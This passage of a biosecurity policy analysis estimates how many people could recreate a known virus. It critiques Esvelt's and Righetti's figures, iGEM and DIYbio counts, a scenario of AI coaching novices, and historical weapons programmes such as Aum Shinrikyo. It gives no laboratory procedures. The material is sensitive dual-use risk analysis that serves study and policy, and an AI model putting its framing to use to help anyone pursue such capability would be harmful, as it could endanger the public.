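Koen Beumer, a social scientist at Utrecht University, disputed the paper's vocabulary more than its numbers. In *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability* (Beumer, 2021), he calls the time estimates valuable but says that wider access does not amount to democratization. He points to three decades of scholarship that uses the word for involving society in how technologies develop, from choosing which problems deserve solving to deciding which technologies to use on them. He argues that treating access as democracy assumes the technologies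 are desirable, which is often what people disagree about, and casts the public as passive recipients of scientists' work.

Jackson and colleagues replied that they had used the word in a narrow dictionary sense, "to make (something) available to all people". They meant only that people with limited resources and training could access the techniques.

Beumer is right about how scholars use the word, but seems wrong to say the paper assumes that wider access is good. Jackson and colleagues wrote it to inform security policy, and they call for constant review of the dangers. Their narrower meaning is the relevant one for estimating how many people can do the work, but it is still too broad, because a technique can be available to many people who couldn't make it work.

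### Kits, community laboratories and student competitions

Counts of people doing biology outside professional laboratories are a more direct check on whether techniques are reaching beginners. One much-repeated figure comes from the biologist Roger Brent. According to *About DIYbio.org*, a history of amateur biology on the movement's own website, he said at a 2010 symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, that roughly 300 people had "hacked DNA" by 1975 and more than 350,000 by 2010. The number grew about 22% a year over those 35 years. But both counts are running totals, so they would include anyone who had done the work once and then forgotten how.

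Kits, which package ready-made materials with instructions, are harder to count. The largest student competition in the field, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), sends its teams kits of standard DNA parts. iGEM announced in *Thank you for another record-breaking year* (2024) that it had sent out a record number, but did not give the figure. Even a full count of kits would be hard to convert into a count of people, since a kit may serve a whole class or go unused.

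Community laboratories are non-profit spaces where amateurs can do laboratory biology. They belong to DIYbio (do-it-yourself biology), a wider movement that took shape in 2008. De Lange, Youngflesh and colleagues (2021), in *Broadening Participation*, call the movement's online directory the most comprehensive list they know of. Any count taken from it would be rough, though. In August 2026 the movement's newsletter, *DIYbio Monthly, Issue #1* (2026), reported a clean-up that corrected out-of-date entries and merged duplicates.

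The directory also lists places rather than people, and many of their users are not beginners. De Lange and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 15% of DIYbio participants had doctoral-level training in biology, and they note that people with professional training often use community laboratories. Adding such people to a count of graduates would count them twice. The survey is 13 years old, so the mix of participants may have changed.

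iGEM has the best record of numbers. Teams of university and school students spend several months designing and building a biological system, then present it to judges. As de Lange and colleagues report, the competition had 5 teams in 2004 and 353 in 2019. The 2024 event drew 438, according to South Shore Press' *Stony Brook University wins third gold medal at international iGEM competition*. For 2025, the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026) gives more than 400. The latest event, in Paris from 13 to 16 November 2026, had over 430, as Imtiaz (2026) reports in *QGEM wins gold medal in Paris for second year in a row*.

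The number of teams grew by about 33% a year up to 2019 and by about 4% a year from then to 2024, and has hardly grown since. The team counts measure yearly intake, so the pool can still grow while they stay level. But they don't support the idea that intake is speeding up.

Some of the growth may have moved to competitions other than iGEM. The SynBio Challenges, whose finals took place in Shenzhen in August 2026, attracted over 3,000 participants in more than 500 teams from nine countries and regions, according to iSynBio's *Shenzhen to Host 2026 SynBio Challenges Finals* (2026). That is more teams than iGEM has. Students can presumably enter both, so the totals may overlap.

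Headcounts are less consistent than team counts. Salisbury, in *Synthetic Biology's Global Competition Crowns Winners* (2026), reports 5,000 students at this year's iGEM. iGEM's own 2024 figure of more than 4,500 included researchers, investors and journalists, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

Thousands of students a year, some still in high school, take part in real genetic engineering projects through the iGEM competition, which would have been impossible in 1975. iGEM's blog reports 119 high-school teams in 2023, and McGill University's *McGill iGEM Wins Grand Prize at the 2025 iGEM Competition* (2025) gives 195 undergraduate institutions for 2025.

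This is much weaker evidence that each of these students could do the work alone, because students get a lot of help. One gold-medal team in 2026 had 20 undergraduates from six colleges, six supervising teachers and support from several research groups, according to China Agricultural University's *八年八金！他们从巴黎载誉归来！* (2026). Its members split the laboratory work, modelling, hardware and public engagement between them, so some may have done little at the bench. Heidelberg's gold-medal team also had 20 students, supervised by two university scientists (Universität Heidelberg, 2026). Outside organisations assemble some high-school teams for schools that have no laboratory, and the Shenzhen contest gives students access to automated equipment that can do part of the handling.

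Medals don't separate the skilled from the unskilled either. In 2024 judges awarded 209 gold medals, 138 silver and 26 bronze, according to iGEM's *The future of synthetic biology shines bright* (2024). About 85% of the 438 teams won a medal, and nearly half won gold. The medals also go to whole teams, so they don't show what each member can do. *iGEM* (2023), a study of the competition as an example of team science, used the record of who had edited each team's web pages to examine how members worked together, but a student can edit many pages without having done the experiments they describe.

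## Counting trained people from degree statistics

Universities keep better records than community laboratories and student competitions do. They report how many people earn each kind of degree every year, so researchers can estimate the credentialed pool by adding up the graduates. To estimate the capable pool, they must then multiply by the share of graduates who could do the work, which nobody has measured for dangerous work. Two published estimates of the capable pool use this method, and both depend far more on guesses about that share than on the degree records. The records show slow growth, roughly 2% a year for the stock of American biologists with doctorates.

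### Two million doctorates and two guesses

Esvelt, in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, his written testimony to a US House subcommittee in December 2021, started from the records of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Over 30 years, more than two million people had earned a doctorate in the life sciences or bioengineering. Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT, assumed that one in twenty of them had any training in a particular laboratory technique, and that one in twenty of those were skilled and practised enough to recreate a known virus from published instructions:

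$$2{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{20} = 5{,}000$$

He gave no source for either fraction. His wording ("even assuming that only one in twenty") suggests he meant both to be low, and he called the result "over 5,000". He added that there might be about as many technicians and students with the same ability, which would roughly double the total.

Only the two million is a count. If it were 10% too high, the answer would fall by 500 people. The fractions matter much more:

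| Share trained in the technique | 1 in 40 of those are skilled enough | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The estimate ranges from 1,250 if both fractions are halved to 20,000 if both are doubled, a sixteenfold range, and the testimony rules out neither end. A survey asking biologists which techniques they have used could measure the share with the training. The share who are skilled enough is harder to measure because people would have to demonstrate their skill at the bench.

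### The later figure of 30,000

Eleven months after the testimony, Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, wrote that "perhaps 30,000" people with doctorates had the skills. This time he started from a much narrower group. The United States had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in 20 years. At least three times as many scientists in related fields could do the same work, he estimated, and the United States trains about a third of such scientists:

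$$(2{,}500 + 3 \times 2{,}500) \times 3 = 30{,}000$$

The two figures count different groups, so they don't mean that the pool grew sixfold in eleven months. The 5,000 could recreate most of the known viruses that have published instructions, while the 30,000 could follow the easiest of those instructions. To account for skill, Esvelt counted only one doctorate in 400 in 2021, but in 2022 he counted every virologist, including those who had trained long ago, moved into management or never done this kind of work.

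The estimates also differ on the United States' share of the world total. The testimony puts American output at 25 doctorates a day, or about 9,100 a year. Even at that rate for the full 30 years, the United States would have produced about one in seven of the two million. The 2022 calculation puts the American share at a third. Both shares could be right, since scientists who work with viruses may be unusually concentrated in the United States, but using one in seven in the 2022 calculation would more than double its result.

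The press reported the larger number. Popular Science's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*, which first appeared in Undark, calls it a "back-of-the-napkin estimate" and quotes several critics. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, had written on Twitter that there are thousands of virologists "but far fewer with these skills", which challenges the assumption that every virologist should be counted. The biologist Zach Adelman objected that the experiments require substantial resources even in ideal circumstances. The biosecurity scholar Milton Leitenberg, who had read the 2021 testimony, objected that an attack would still be difficult for someone who had made a virus. Those two objections concern access and later stages of the risk chain, so someone could accept both and still believe that 30,000 people have the laboratory skill. None of the critics in the article gives an alternative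 number.

### Sorting people into three groups

Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, built a more detailed estimate in 2025. It divides people into three groups: those with doctorates in wet-lab biology, those with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. For each group, Righetti starts with the number of Americans in one yearly cohort, multiplies by the number of cohorts in the current population, counts only those who could afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the world.

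| Factor | Wet-lab biology doctorates | STEM bachelor's degrees | Everyone else | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans per year | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million | official counts, with a judgement about which fields belong |
| Years' worth of people | 16 | 25 | 40 | past degree counts and a judged loss of skill |
| Share who could afford it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | judgement from data on wealth |
| US to world | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | judgement from several comparisons |
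| Product | 87,000 | 23 million | 192 million | |
| Righetti's final figure | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |

Even the figures at the top of the table depend on judgement. American universities award about 10,000 biology doctorates a year, but many of those graduates work at a computer or in the field, so Righetti had to decide which specialties teach relevant bench skills. Counting two broad categories in the 2022 data gives 2,600 people. Counting a longer list of specialties from the older classification in the 2019 data gives 3,600. Most of that difference comes from using different categories, since the total number of biology doctorates was lower in 2019.

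The workforce includes about 45 graduating classes. Classes in the late 1970s were 35% to 40% as large as today's, so the 45 together equal about 29 classes of today's size. Righetti then allows for skills going out of date, at between 0.5% and 5% a year for people with doctorates, which reduces the total to 16. Experts Righetti consulted were unsure how to handle this, because older biologists may have missed new methods but also have more experience and may relearn quickly. If skills did not fade at all, the pool would be about 80% larger.

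Righetti chose a multiplier of 3.5 for the rest of the world after considering the United States' share of high-income people, research spending and universities. The multiplier is smaller than population alone would suggest because it applies only to people with both the education and the money. The United States has one twenty-fifth of the world's population but a far larger share of these people.

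For wet-lab doctorates, the four factors give 87,000 people, which Righetti rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after checking against private sources. A biosecurity consulting firm had also made an unpublished estimate from other data, including the number of journal articles from each country. Readers can't check the 50% increase, but the result is close to Sotos's count of 180,000 frequent authors, which was based on publications instead of degrees.

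### From 220 million people to 89,000

Two rates then shrink these groups. One is the share who could recreate a known virus in a working laboratory with nobody trying to stop them. The other is the share of those people who would also get past the obstacles outside such a laboratory, including safeguards and the police. The tables in the body of Righetti's paper give these values:

| Group | People | Succeed in the laboratory | Also succeed in practice | Remaining |
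|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 19,500 |
| STEM bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 52,000 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 26,000 |
| Total | | | | 97,500 |

Righetti's published total is 89,000, with a 90% interval from 23,000 to 405,000. It comes from a simulation that draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times, so the total may not exactly equal the product of the central values.

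The summary table at the front of the paper doesn't reproduce that total. It rounds the laboratory rate for everyone else up from 0.05% to 0.1% and gives 33% where the body has 26%, so multiplying its figures gives about 152,000 people. The table also mislabels the practical success rate as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The body of the paper makes clear that the row shows the share who succeed, and that Righetti expects people with doctorates to do better. Taken literally, the label would give about 278,000 people and would mean that biologists with doctorates get caught more often than novices.

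Another table lists the three groups as 22,000, 100,000 and 49,000, which add up to 171,000, but it lists the total as 89,000. Part of the text describes a practical success rate of 50% for people without wet-lab doctorates. Using 50% instead of 26% gives 100,000 and 50,000 for the two larger groups, so the table may mix two versions of the estimate. Or the group figures may be averages, which a few very large simulated values would raise, while the total is a median.

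These apparent editorial slips show how sensitive the total is to the assumed rates. Rounding 0.05% up to 0.1% adds 26,000 people, more than all the biologists with doctorates in the calculation. Nobody's judgement is precise enough to tell a rate of one in 2,000 from one in 1,000 in a group of 200 million people.

The 89,000 also leaves out capable people whom safeguards or the police would stop. Applying only the laboratory step leaves about 330,000, which is the better figure to compare with Esvelt's. For people with doctorates, the two estimates nearly match, since 20% of 150,000 is 30,000. Righetti explains that Esvelt counted only people who already had the skills, whereas the GovAI estimate starts with a wider group and narrows it. The match is weak confirmation, because Righetti discussed the work with many people, including Esvelt.

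### Where the success rates come from

Righetti rates the evidence on the number of people as strong and the evidence on laboratory success as weak. Some experts interviewed for the paper thought that a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources.

The numerical estimates Righetti compared are no closer together. In a 2024 report by Rose and colleagues, 12 experts put the chance of success at 55% to 75% for highly skilled people and 0% to 5% for novices. A survey of experts and forecasters implied about 11% for biologists with doctorates and 1% for STEM graduates. Error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, suggested 13% and 0.02%. Righetti settled on 20% and 1%, with ranges of 5% to 50% and 0.1% to 4%. At the time, Righetti knew of no public study that measured how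 well non-experts do lab work, and the trials that have begun since use harmless tasks.

The rates also depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that about half give up each time the required effort doubles, so of those who put in one month, 32% last three months and 8% last a year. In the survey, the median estimate of a STEM graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after twelve. The 1% in the model is therefore an average over many people who soon quit and a few who persist. If "capable" meant able to succeed with a year of steady effort, the share would be several times larger, even though people's skills would be the same.

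The estimated number of STEM graduates ranges from 10 million to 40 million, a factor of 4. The practical success rate varies by a factor of 7, and the laboratory success rate by a factor of 40. On a logarithmic scale, the laboratory rate accounts for about 70% of the variance in the product of all three, and the number of people for about 10%, so better degree statistics would hardly narrow the estimate for this group. They would help more for people with doctorates, where the number of people and the laboratory rate each have a tenfold range.

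### The AI scenario

Righetti then considers a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems are good enough to coach people through the work. It assumes that a trial has found that AI raises the share of STEM graduates who complete the laboratory work within three months by ten percentage points, and that AI also helps them produce plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. The scenario leaves out new safeguards to show what safeguards would be worth.

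The laboratory success rate doubles for biologists with doctorates, from 20% to 40%. For STEM graduates it goes from 1% to 11%, and for everyone else to 1%. The practical success rates stay the same, because two effects roughly cancel: AI makes that stage easier, but the people who reach it are now less exceptional. The simulated total rises from 89,000 to 981,000, with a 90% interval from 206,000 to 4.87 million. Multiplying the central values gives 1.13 million:

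| Group | Remaining, baseline | Remaining, AI scenario | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology doctorates | 19,500 | 39,000 | 19,500 |
| STEM bachelor's degrees | 52,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| Everyone else | 26,000 | 520,000 | 494,000 |
| Total | 97,500 | 1,131,000 | 1,033,500 |

People without wet-lab doctorates account for 98% of the increase, mainly because there are so many of them. Each percentage point of laboratory success among 20 million STEM graduates adds 52,000 people after the practical step, more than the total for doctorates even after their success rate doubles. Experts also have less room to improve, since a 20% success rate can rise fivefold at most, while a 1% rate could in principle rise a hundredfold.

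Nearly half the increase comes from the third group, whose success rate rises twentyfold from the 0.05% used in the body. In a note on the scenario, Righetti gives reasons for changing the other two rates but doesn't mention this one. The trial that defines the scenario would involve only STEM graduates, so its result wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the rate for the other 200 million people. If their rate stayed at 0.05%, the total would be about 637,000, a rise of six and a half times instead of more than eleven.

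### From the pool to a yearly risk

The model multiplies the number of people by their yearly chance of attempting an attack, and then by a 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an attempt at 0.3 per million for biologists with doctorates, 0.03 per million for STEM graduates and 0.01 per million for everyone else, relying mostly on comparisons with other rare kinds of violence. In the AI scenario, the rates for STEM graduates and everyone else double, on the reasoning that people are more likely to attempt something when they expect it to work.

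| Group | Attempts per 1,000 years, baseline | Attempts per 1,000 years, AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology doctorates | 5.9 | 11.7 |
| STEM bachelor's degrees | 1.6 | 34.3 |
| Everyone else | 0.3 | 10.4 |
| Total | 7.7 | 56.4 |

A fifth of the first of these totals is 1.5 epidemics per 1,000 years, or 0.15% a year, and the simulations also give 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%). A fifth of the second is 11.3 epidemics per 1,000 years, or 1.1% a year, and the simulations give 1.05% (interval 0.15% to 12.75%).

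The pool grows elevenfold while the risk grows sevenfold, because the newcomers are less likely to make an attempt than the biologists already able to. At baseline, people with doctorates make up 20% of the pool and account for three-quarters of the expected attempts. Without the assumed rise in willingness, the yearly risk in the AI scenario would be about 0.7%. More than a third of the final risk therefore comes from a guess about how people would react to better tools, and degree records and laboratory trials provide no evidence about that.

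Transformer treats the extreme rarity of biological attacks as somewhat reassuring, given that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 biology doctorates a year. This rarity suggests that very few trained people want to attack anyone, but it is much weaker evidence about how many could. Righetti's baseline implies about a 1% chance each year that some capable person makes an attempt, and at that rate there is a 78% chance of seeing no attempts in 25 years. With three times as many capable people, the chance would still be nearly 50%.

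### What eleven reviewers estimated

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in past forecasting tournaments, to fill in the model themselves in March and April 2025. The experts came from different sides of the debate. They included Rocco Casagrande, the owner of Gryphon Scientific, which produced the study of how fast 22 techniques spread, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written about whether fears of biological weapons are justified. Righetti paid them, suggested they spend about five hours, and let them revise their answers after seeing everyone else's.

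| | Righetti, baseline | Median expert, baseline | Righetti, AI scenario | Median expert, AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able | 89,000 | 75,000 | 981,000 | 350,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 0.2% | 1.05% | 0.6% |

Across all eleven reviewers, the median chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year at the baseline and 0.6% in the AI scenario. The experts' baseline for the number of people was close to Righetti's, but they expected AI to multiply it by less than five instead of eleven. Both groups of reviewers also gave the "everyone else" category a lower practical success rate than Righetti did. The median expert's range was 5.5% to 40%, compared with Righetti's 10% to 70%.

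Agreement on the baseline is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own. Righetti acknowledges that this made their answers better informed but risked anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already seen. The medians also hide much of the disagreement, since some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input didn't overlap. The lower figure for the AI scenario may be more informative, because there the reviewers moved away from Righetti's estimate.

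### How fast the number of degrees is growing

The growth rate of the credentialed pool is easier to establish. The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics gives yearly US counts from 2014 to 2024 in *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and citizenship status*, which it compiles from a survey of new doctorates.

| Field | 2014 | 2024 | Change |
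|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 53,986 | 58,131 | +7.7% |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 8,868 | 9,700 | +9.4% |
| of which: computational biology, bioinformatics and biostatistics | 465 | 805 | +73.1% |
| of which: microbiology and immunology | 1,133 | 1,092 | −3.6% |
| of which: molecular biology | 670 | 872 | +30.1% |
| of which: biochemistry and biophysics | 1,006 | 926 | −8.0% |

The number of biology doctorates grew by about 0.9% a year over the decade. Computational fields accounted for 340 of the 832 extra graduates. The last three rows roughly match the specialties that Righetti treats as wet-lab biology. Together they rose from 2,809 doctorates to 2,890, or 2.9%, in ten years.

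The choice of years matters here as much as it does for DNA prices. Biology doctorates fell to 8,131 in 2021, during the pandemic, and a count that starts that year shows growth of 6% a year. The agency also changed its classification in 2021 and warns that figures for individual fields may not be comparable with those from earlier years. Cell and developmental biology appears to shrink by 64% over the decade and general biology to grow by 94%, probably more because of the reclassification than because students chose different fields. The total for all of biology should be more reliable than the figure for any one field.

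These are yearly intakes, and the stock of people with doctorates grows faster than the intake does. By Righetti's figures, the class now reaching the end of its working life is about 37% as large as the newest one, and the whole stock equals 29 of today's classes. Each year the stock therefore gains one class and loses 0.37 of one:

$$\frac{1 - 0.37}{29} \approx 2.2\%$$

That holds even if the intake stops growing, although the rate will fall as larger classes reach retirement. At 2.2% a year, the stock would take about 110 years to grow elevenfold, the increase in Righetti's AI scenario. If the pool of capable people is growing quickly, extra American doctorates can't be the main reason.

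The survey covers only research doctorates, which require a dissertation or an equivalent project, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. It leaves out the technicians and students whom Esvelt thought might be as numerous as the capable people with doctorates. It also leaves out everyone trained abroad, who make up at least two-thirds of the total by the multipliers in both estimates. Fixed multipliers of 3 or 3.5 stay accurate only if the number of trained biologists grows as fast in the rest of the world as in the United States. If it is growing faster abroad, the pool is growing faster than the American figures suggest, and the multipliers are already out of date.

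## Groups that had trained people and money

Esvelt and Righetti both had to guess what share of trained people could do the work. The results of a few groups that had trained people and money and attempted something comparable provide a rough check on those guesses. One attempt was an experiment in the 1960s, in which a US weapons laboratory asked physicists to design a nuclear weapon. The others were real biological weapons programmes, four run by states and one by a Japanese cult. Together, these attempts show that credentials and money don't guarantee success, but there are too few to show how often trained people would succeed.

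### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960, American analysts began writing about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state might build one next. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California set out to test whether such a state could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. In spring 1964 it gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

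According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the rules required the physicists to produce a "credible" design with a militarily significant yield. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified help with computing and technical questions. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the facial expressions of someone who knew the answer might have steered them. Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three and required about three person-years of labor.

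The experiment ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", in which Livermore's own weapon designers calculated how the device would have performed, using computer codes that the team had never seen. Government reviewers have deleted the result from the public version of the report. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that, according to the surviving fragments, Livermore's calculations disagreed with the team's figures and the team's confidence in its predicted yield seemed unwarranted. He concludes that there is no evidence the design was a success, and suspects that it would have produced a few kilotons at most.

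Some evidence suggests that the design would have worked. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, had told the team that its device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. In documents that the National Security Archive has since published, Frank calls the experiment a success and a State Department notice describes the design as "workable". Both statements date from the time, which makes them better evidence than Dobson's recollection. But Frank's comes from the laboratory that ran the experiment, and the notice comes from an official passing on what he had heard. The team probably succeeded, but neither statement includes the calculations, and outsiders can't verify the result.

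Even a clear pass would be weak evidence about physicists in general. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Livermore chose its researchers strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. A single success is also compatible with a very low success rate. If only 5% of such teams could design a working weapon, a single trial would still have a 5% chance of success.

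The physicists produced only a design on paper. They built nothing and handled no nuclear material. The report estimated that making the material would require a plant costing about $60 million, with several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year. Three people were enough for the design, but the experiment did not test the skills of the much larger workforce needed for the rest of the job. Wellerstein makes the same point about headlines saying that the students "built" a bomb.

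### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the years before 1995. It had far more money than most violent groups. Righetti cites inflation-adjusted estimates that the cult was worth between $500 million and $2 billion and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Its weapons spending was more than sixty times what al-Qaeda spent on the September 11 attacks. Righetti says only that more than five members worked on the weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) describes them as dedicated and highly motivated.

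The cult never produced a biological weapon capable of causing mass casualties, but it made the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Fox News reports that the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000.

The fullest account of both efforts is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. The team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult.

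Rosenau attributes part of the failure to the kind of organisation Aum was. Sound scientific judgement is difficult in a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent group, and cults may be the groups least suited to such work. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same cult, with the same leaders and money, made sarin. The biological work must also have demanded skills that its members lacked. When Danzig presented the study, he said that biology requires a "hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

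Aum is therefore a better test of whether money gives a group capability than of whether credentials do. Its members were educated, but a degree in another field doesn't put someone in the pool of people with biology credentials. A group with the same budget and a dozen experienced microbiologists would have tested credentials much more rigorously, but no such group outside a government is on record.

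According to Fox News, the same study also found that persistence was key to the cult's success with sarin, since terrorists need time for trial and error. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, adds that repeated failures did not dissuade the group. Its biological record shows what it had achieved by 1995, but it might have achieved more with more time.

### The argument that skill and organisation keep the pool small

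Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, has made the most detailed case that trained people are often not capable people. Studies of past programmes, argues Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, show that gathering the right information and expertise is not enough to guarantee success. Her 2014 book of the same name compares five programmes. The spending figures below are the ones Righetti cites, and those for the four states come from her book. (Righetti says that Aum's figure is adjusted for inflation but doesn't say whether the others are.)

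| Programme | Estimated spending | Working biological weapon, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | $35 billion | yes |
| United States | $700 million | yes |
| Iraq | $80 million | no |
| Aum Shinrikyo | $60 million, including chemical weapons | no |
| South Africa | $30 million | no |

Her explanation starts from tacit knowledge, the skill that written instructions leave out. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she says that some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, and some is part of how an organisation arranges its work.

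Her best evidence is a Soviet case. An institute in Russia developed a weapon and sent full instructions and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff were professionals with state backing, but they could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. The transfer took five years. If so much of the skill belongs to teams, counting capable individuals is the wrong way to measure capability, because a large group of qualified strangers may be unable to do what a much smaller group of long-standing colleagues can.

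Kathleen Vogel similarly argues that analysts concentrate on technical factors and neglect the social conditions that make a technology work. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, argue that neglecting tacit knowledge distorts perceptions of the threat. They distinguish knowledge that someone could write down but hasn't, bodily skill that comes only with practice, and knowledge that specialists from different fields hold jointly. They concede that information and communications technology has partly eroded tacit knowledge. Knowledge that could be written down is presumably the most affected, because a video or a forum post can supply it.

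Reviewers of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book mostly agreed with her, but two of their objections in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) matter for estimating the pool. The political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that the book never clearly defines success. He noted that the South African programme did achieve its main task of supplying weapons for assassinations. He also pointed to an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979, when, according to the book, the weapon was unfinished. He argued that the release might have killed tens of thousands of people had the wind been different. Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and that an agent alone is not a weapon.

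Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's test is much stricter than the one behind the estimates based on degrees, for which Esvelt and Righetti asked who could recreate a known virus in a laboratory. A programme could fail her test even if it employed dozens of people who could do that. Her cases are evidence about the whole risk chain, so they can't show that 5,000 or 30,000 is too high a count of people able to do the laboratory part.

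Hymans's other objection was that the Soviet programme is hard to fit into her explanation, since it is unclear how its managers accomplished anything if they did the opposite of what good science requires. She answered that some able directors worked around the system. Political interference damaged the Iraqi programme, she argued, while South Africa's director had complete freedom and used it for personal gain. Each explanation is plausible, but the framework has eight factors and only five programmes to test them on, so many combinations of factors would fit the same outcomes.

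### Tools that replace skill

The most common reply is that technology keeps reducing the need for skill. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* collects several versions of this argument. In 2009, the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye called synthetic biology a "well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge", and the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker expected its tools to end up in commercial kits. Part of this has happened. Companies now sell ready-made genes, and none of the five programmes had today's services.

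*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* answers with an analogy from a workshop. Aircraft makers assemble planes from standard parts, but this doesn't enable the public to build and fly one. The paper also describes an iGEM student who gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because there was too little time to learn the basics, and more experienced people who told amateur biologists that one simple hand technique had taken weeks to learn. Needing a few weeks of practice would put off a casual experimenter, but would hardly deter a group with years to work and $60 million.

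Roger Brent, the biologist who estimated how many people had "hacked DNA", and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security, because AI models can put into words much of what a project needs. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to make a bomb. The example shows that one determined person can succeed at demanding technical work, but Aum also succeeded at chemistry, so it is weak evidence about biological weapons.

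Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that AI advice is still written instruction, and that a beginner can't tell when it is wrong. Evidence from old weapons programmes can't settle this disagreement, but it can be settled by trials that compare beginners working with and without AI.

### Who tries, and how few have

Bleek counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and spread biological weapons of this kind: Aum's, and the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001. The letters killed people. The suspect, Bruce Ivins, was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. If he was responsible, an experienced insider succeeded where Aum had failed despite its wealth, which fits the view that practice matters more than money.

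Suppose Iraq, South Africa and Aum were a fair sample of groups with tens of millions of dollars. If half of such groups could succeed, all three would still fail one time in eight. Researchers would need 59 failures in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate of one in twenty or higher.

People who join violent cults or work for dictators are also not a representative sample of biologists, and secrecy makes their work harder. Hymans argues that the states and groups that most want such weapons are the least likely to succeed, because they violate the norms of professional science. If he is right, their failures are weak evidence of how many biologists could do the work.

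Such attacks are also rare partly because attackers choose other weapons. People with long laboratory experience, interviewed by Olvera for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, said that attackers usually prefer bombs, guns or other weapons that are cheaper and easier to control.

One clear failure disproves the claim that money and educated people are sufficient, but it can't show what share of trained people are capable. Experts who know this history still disagree enormously about that share. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic biologists and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000 (6% to 10%), before adding the private sector. Michael Montague, who argues that one step is vastly harder than the rest, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and arrived at 40 to 70 (about 0.01%). Montague's stricter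 allowance for laboratory access explains part of the gap. Under either estimate, most trained biologists would fail, so Aum's failure is consistent with both.

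## Automated and remote laboratories

The biological weapons programmes all needed people who could do the laboratory work by hand. A biologist can now leave some of that work to a robot or pay a company to do it. If people outside the field could hand off a whole project this way, the pool of capable people could grow quickly. There is little sign of this so far. Automation has mostly let experts run more experiments, and most of the growth figures people cite measure that increase in experiments.

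### What each arrangement replaces

| Arrangement | Who does the bench work | What the user no longer needs | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot for one task, such as moving liquids | the robot does that task and the user does the rest | a steady hand for one repetitive job | all the other skills, plus setting up the machine |
| Contract laboratory | the company's staff | bench skill for the work ordered | knowing what to order and how to judge the result |
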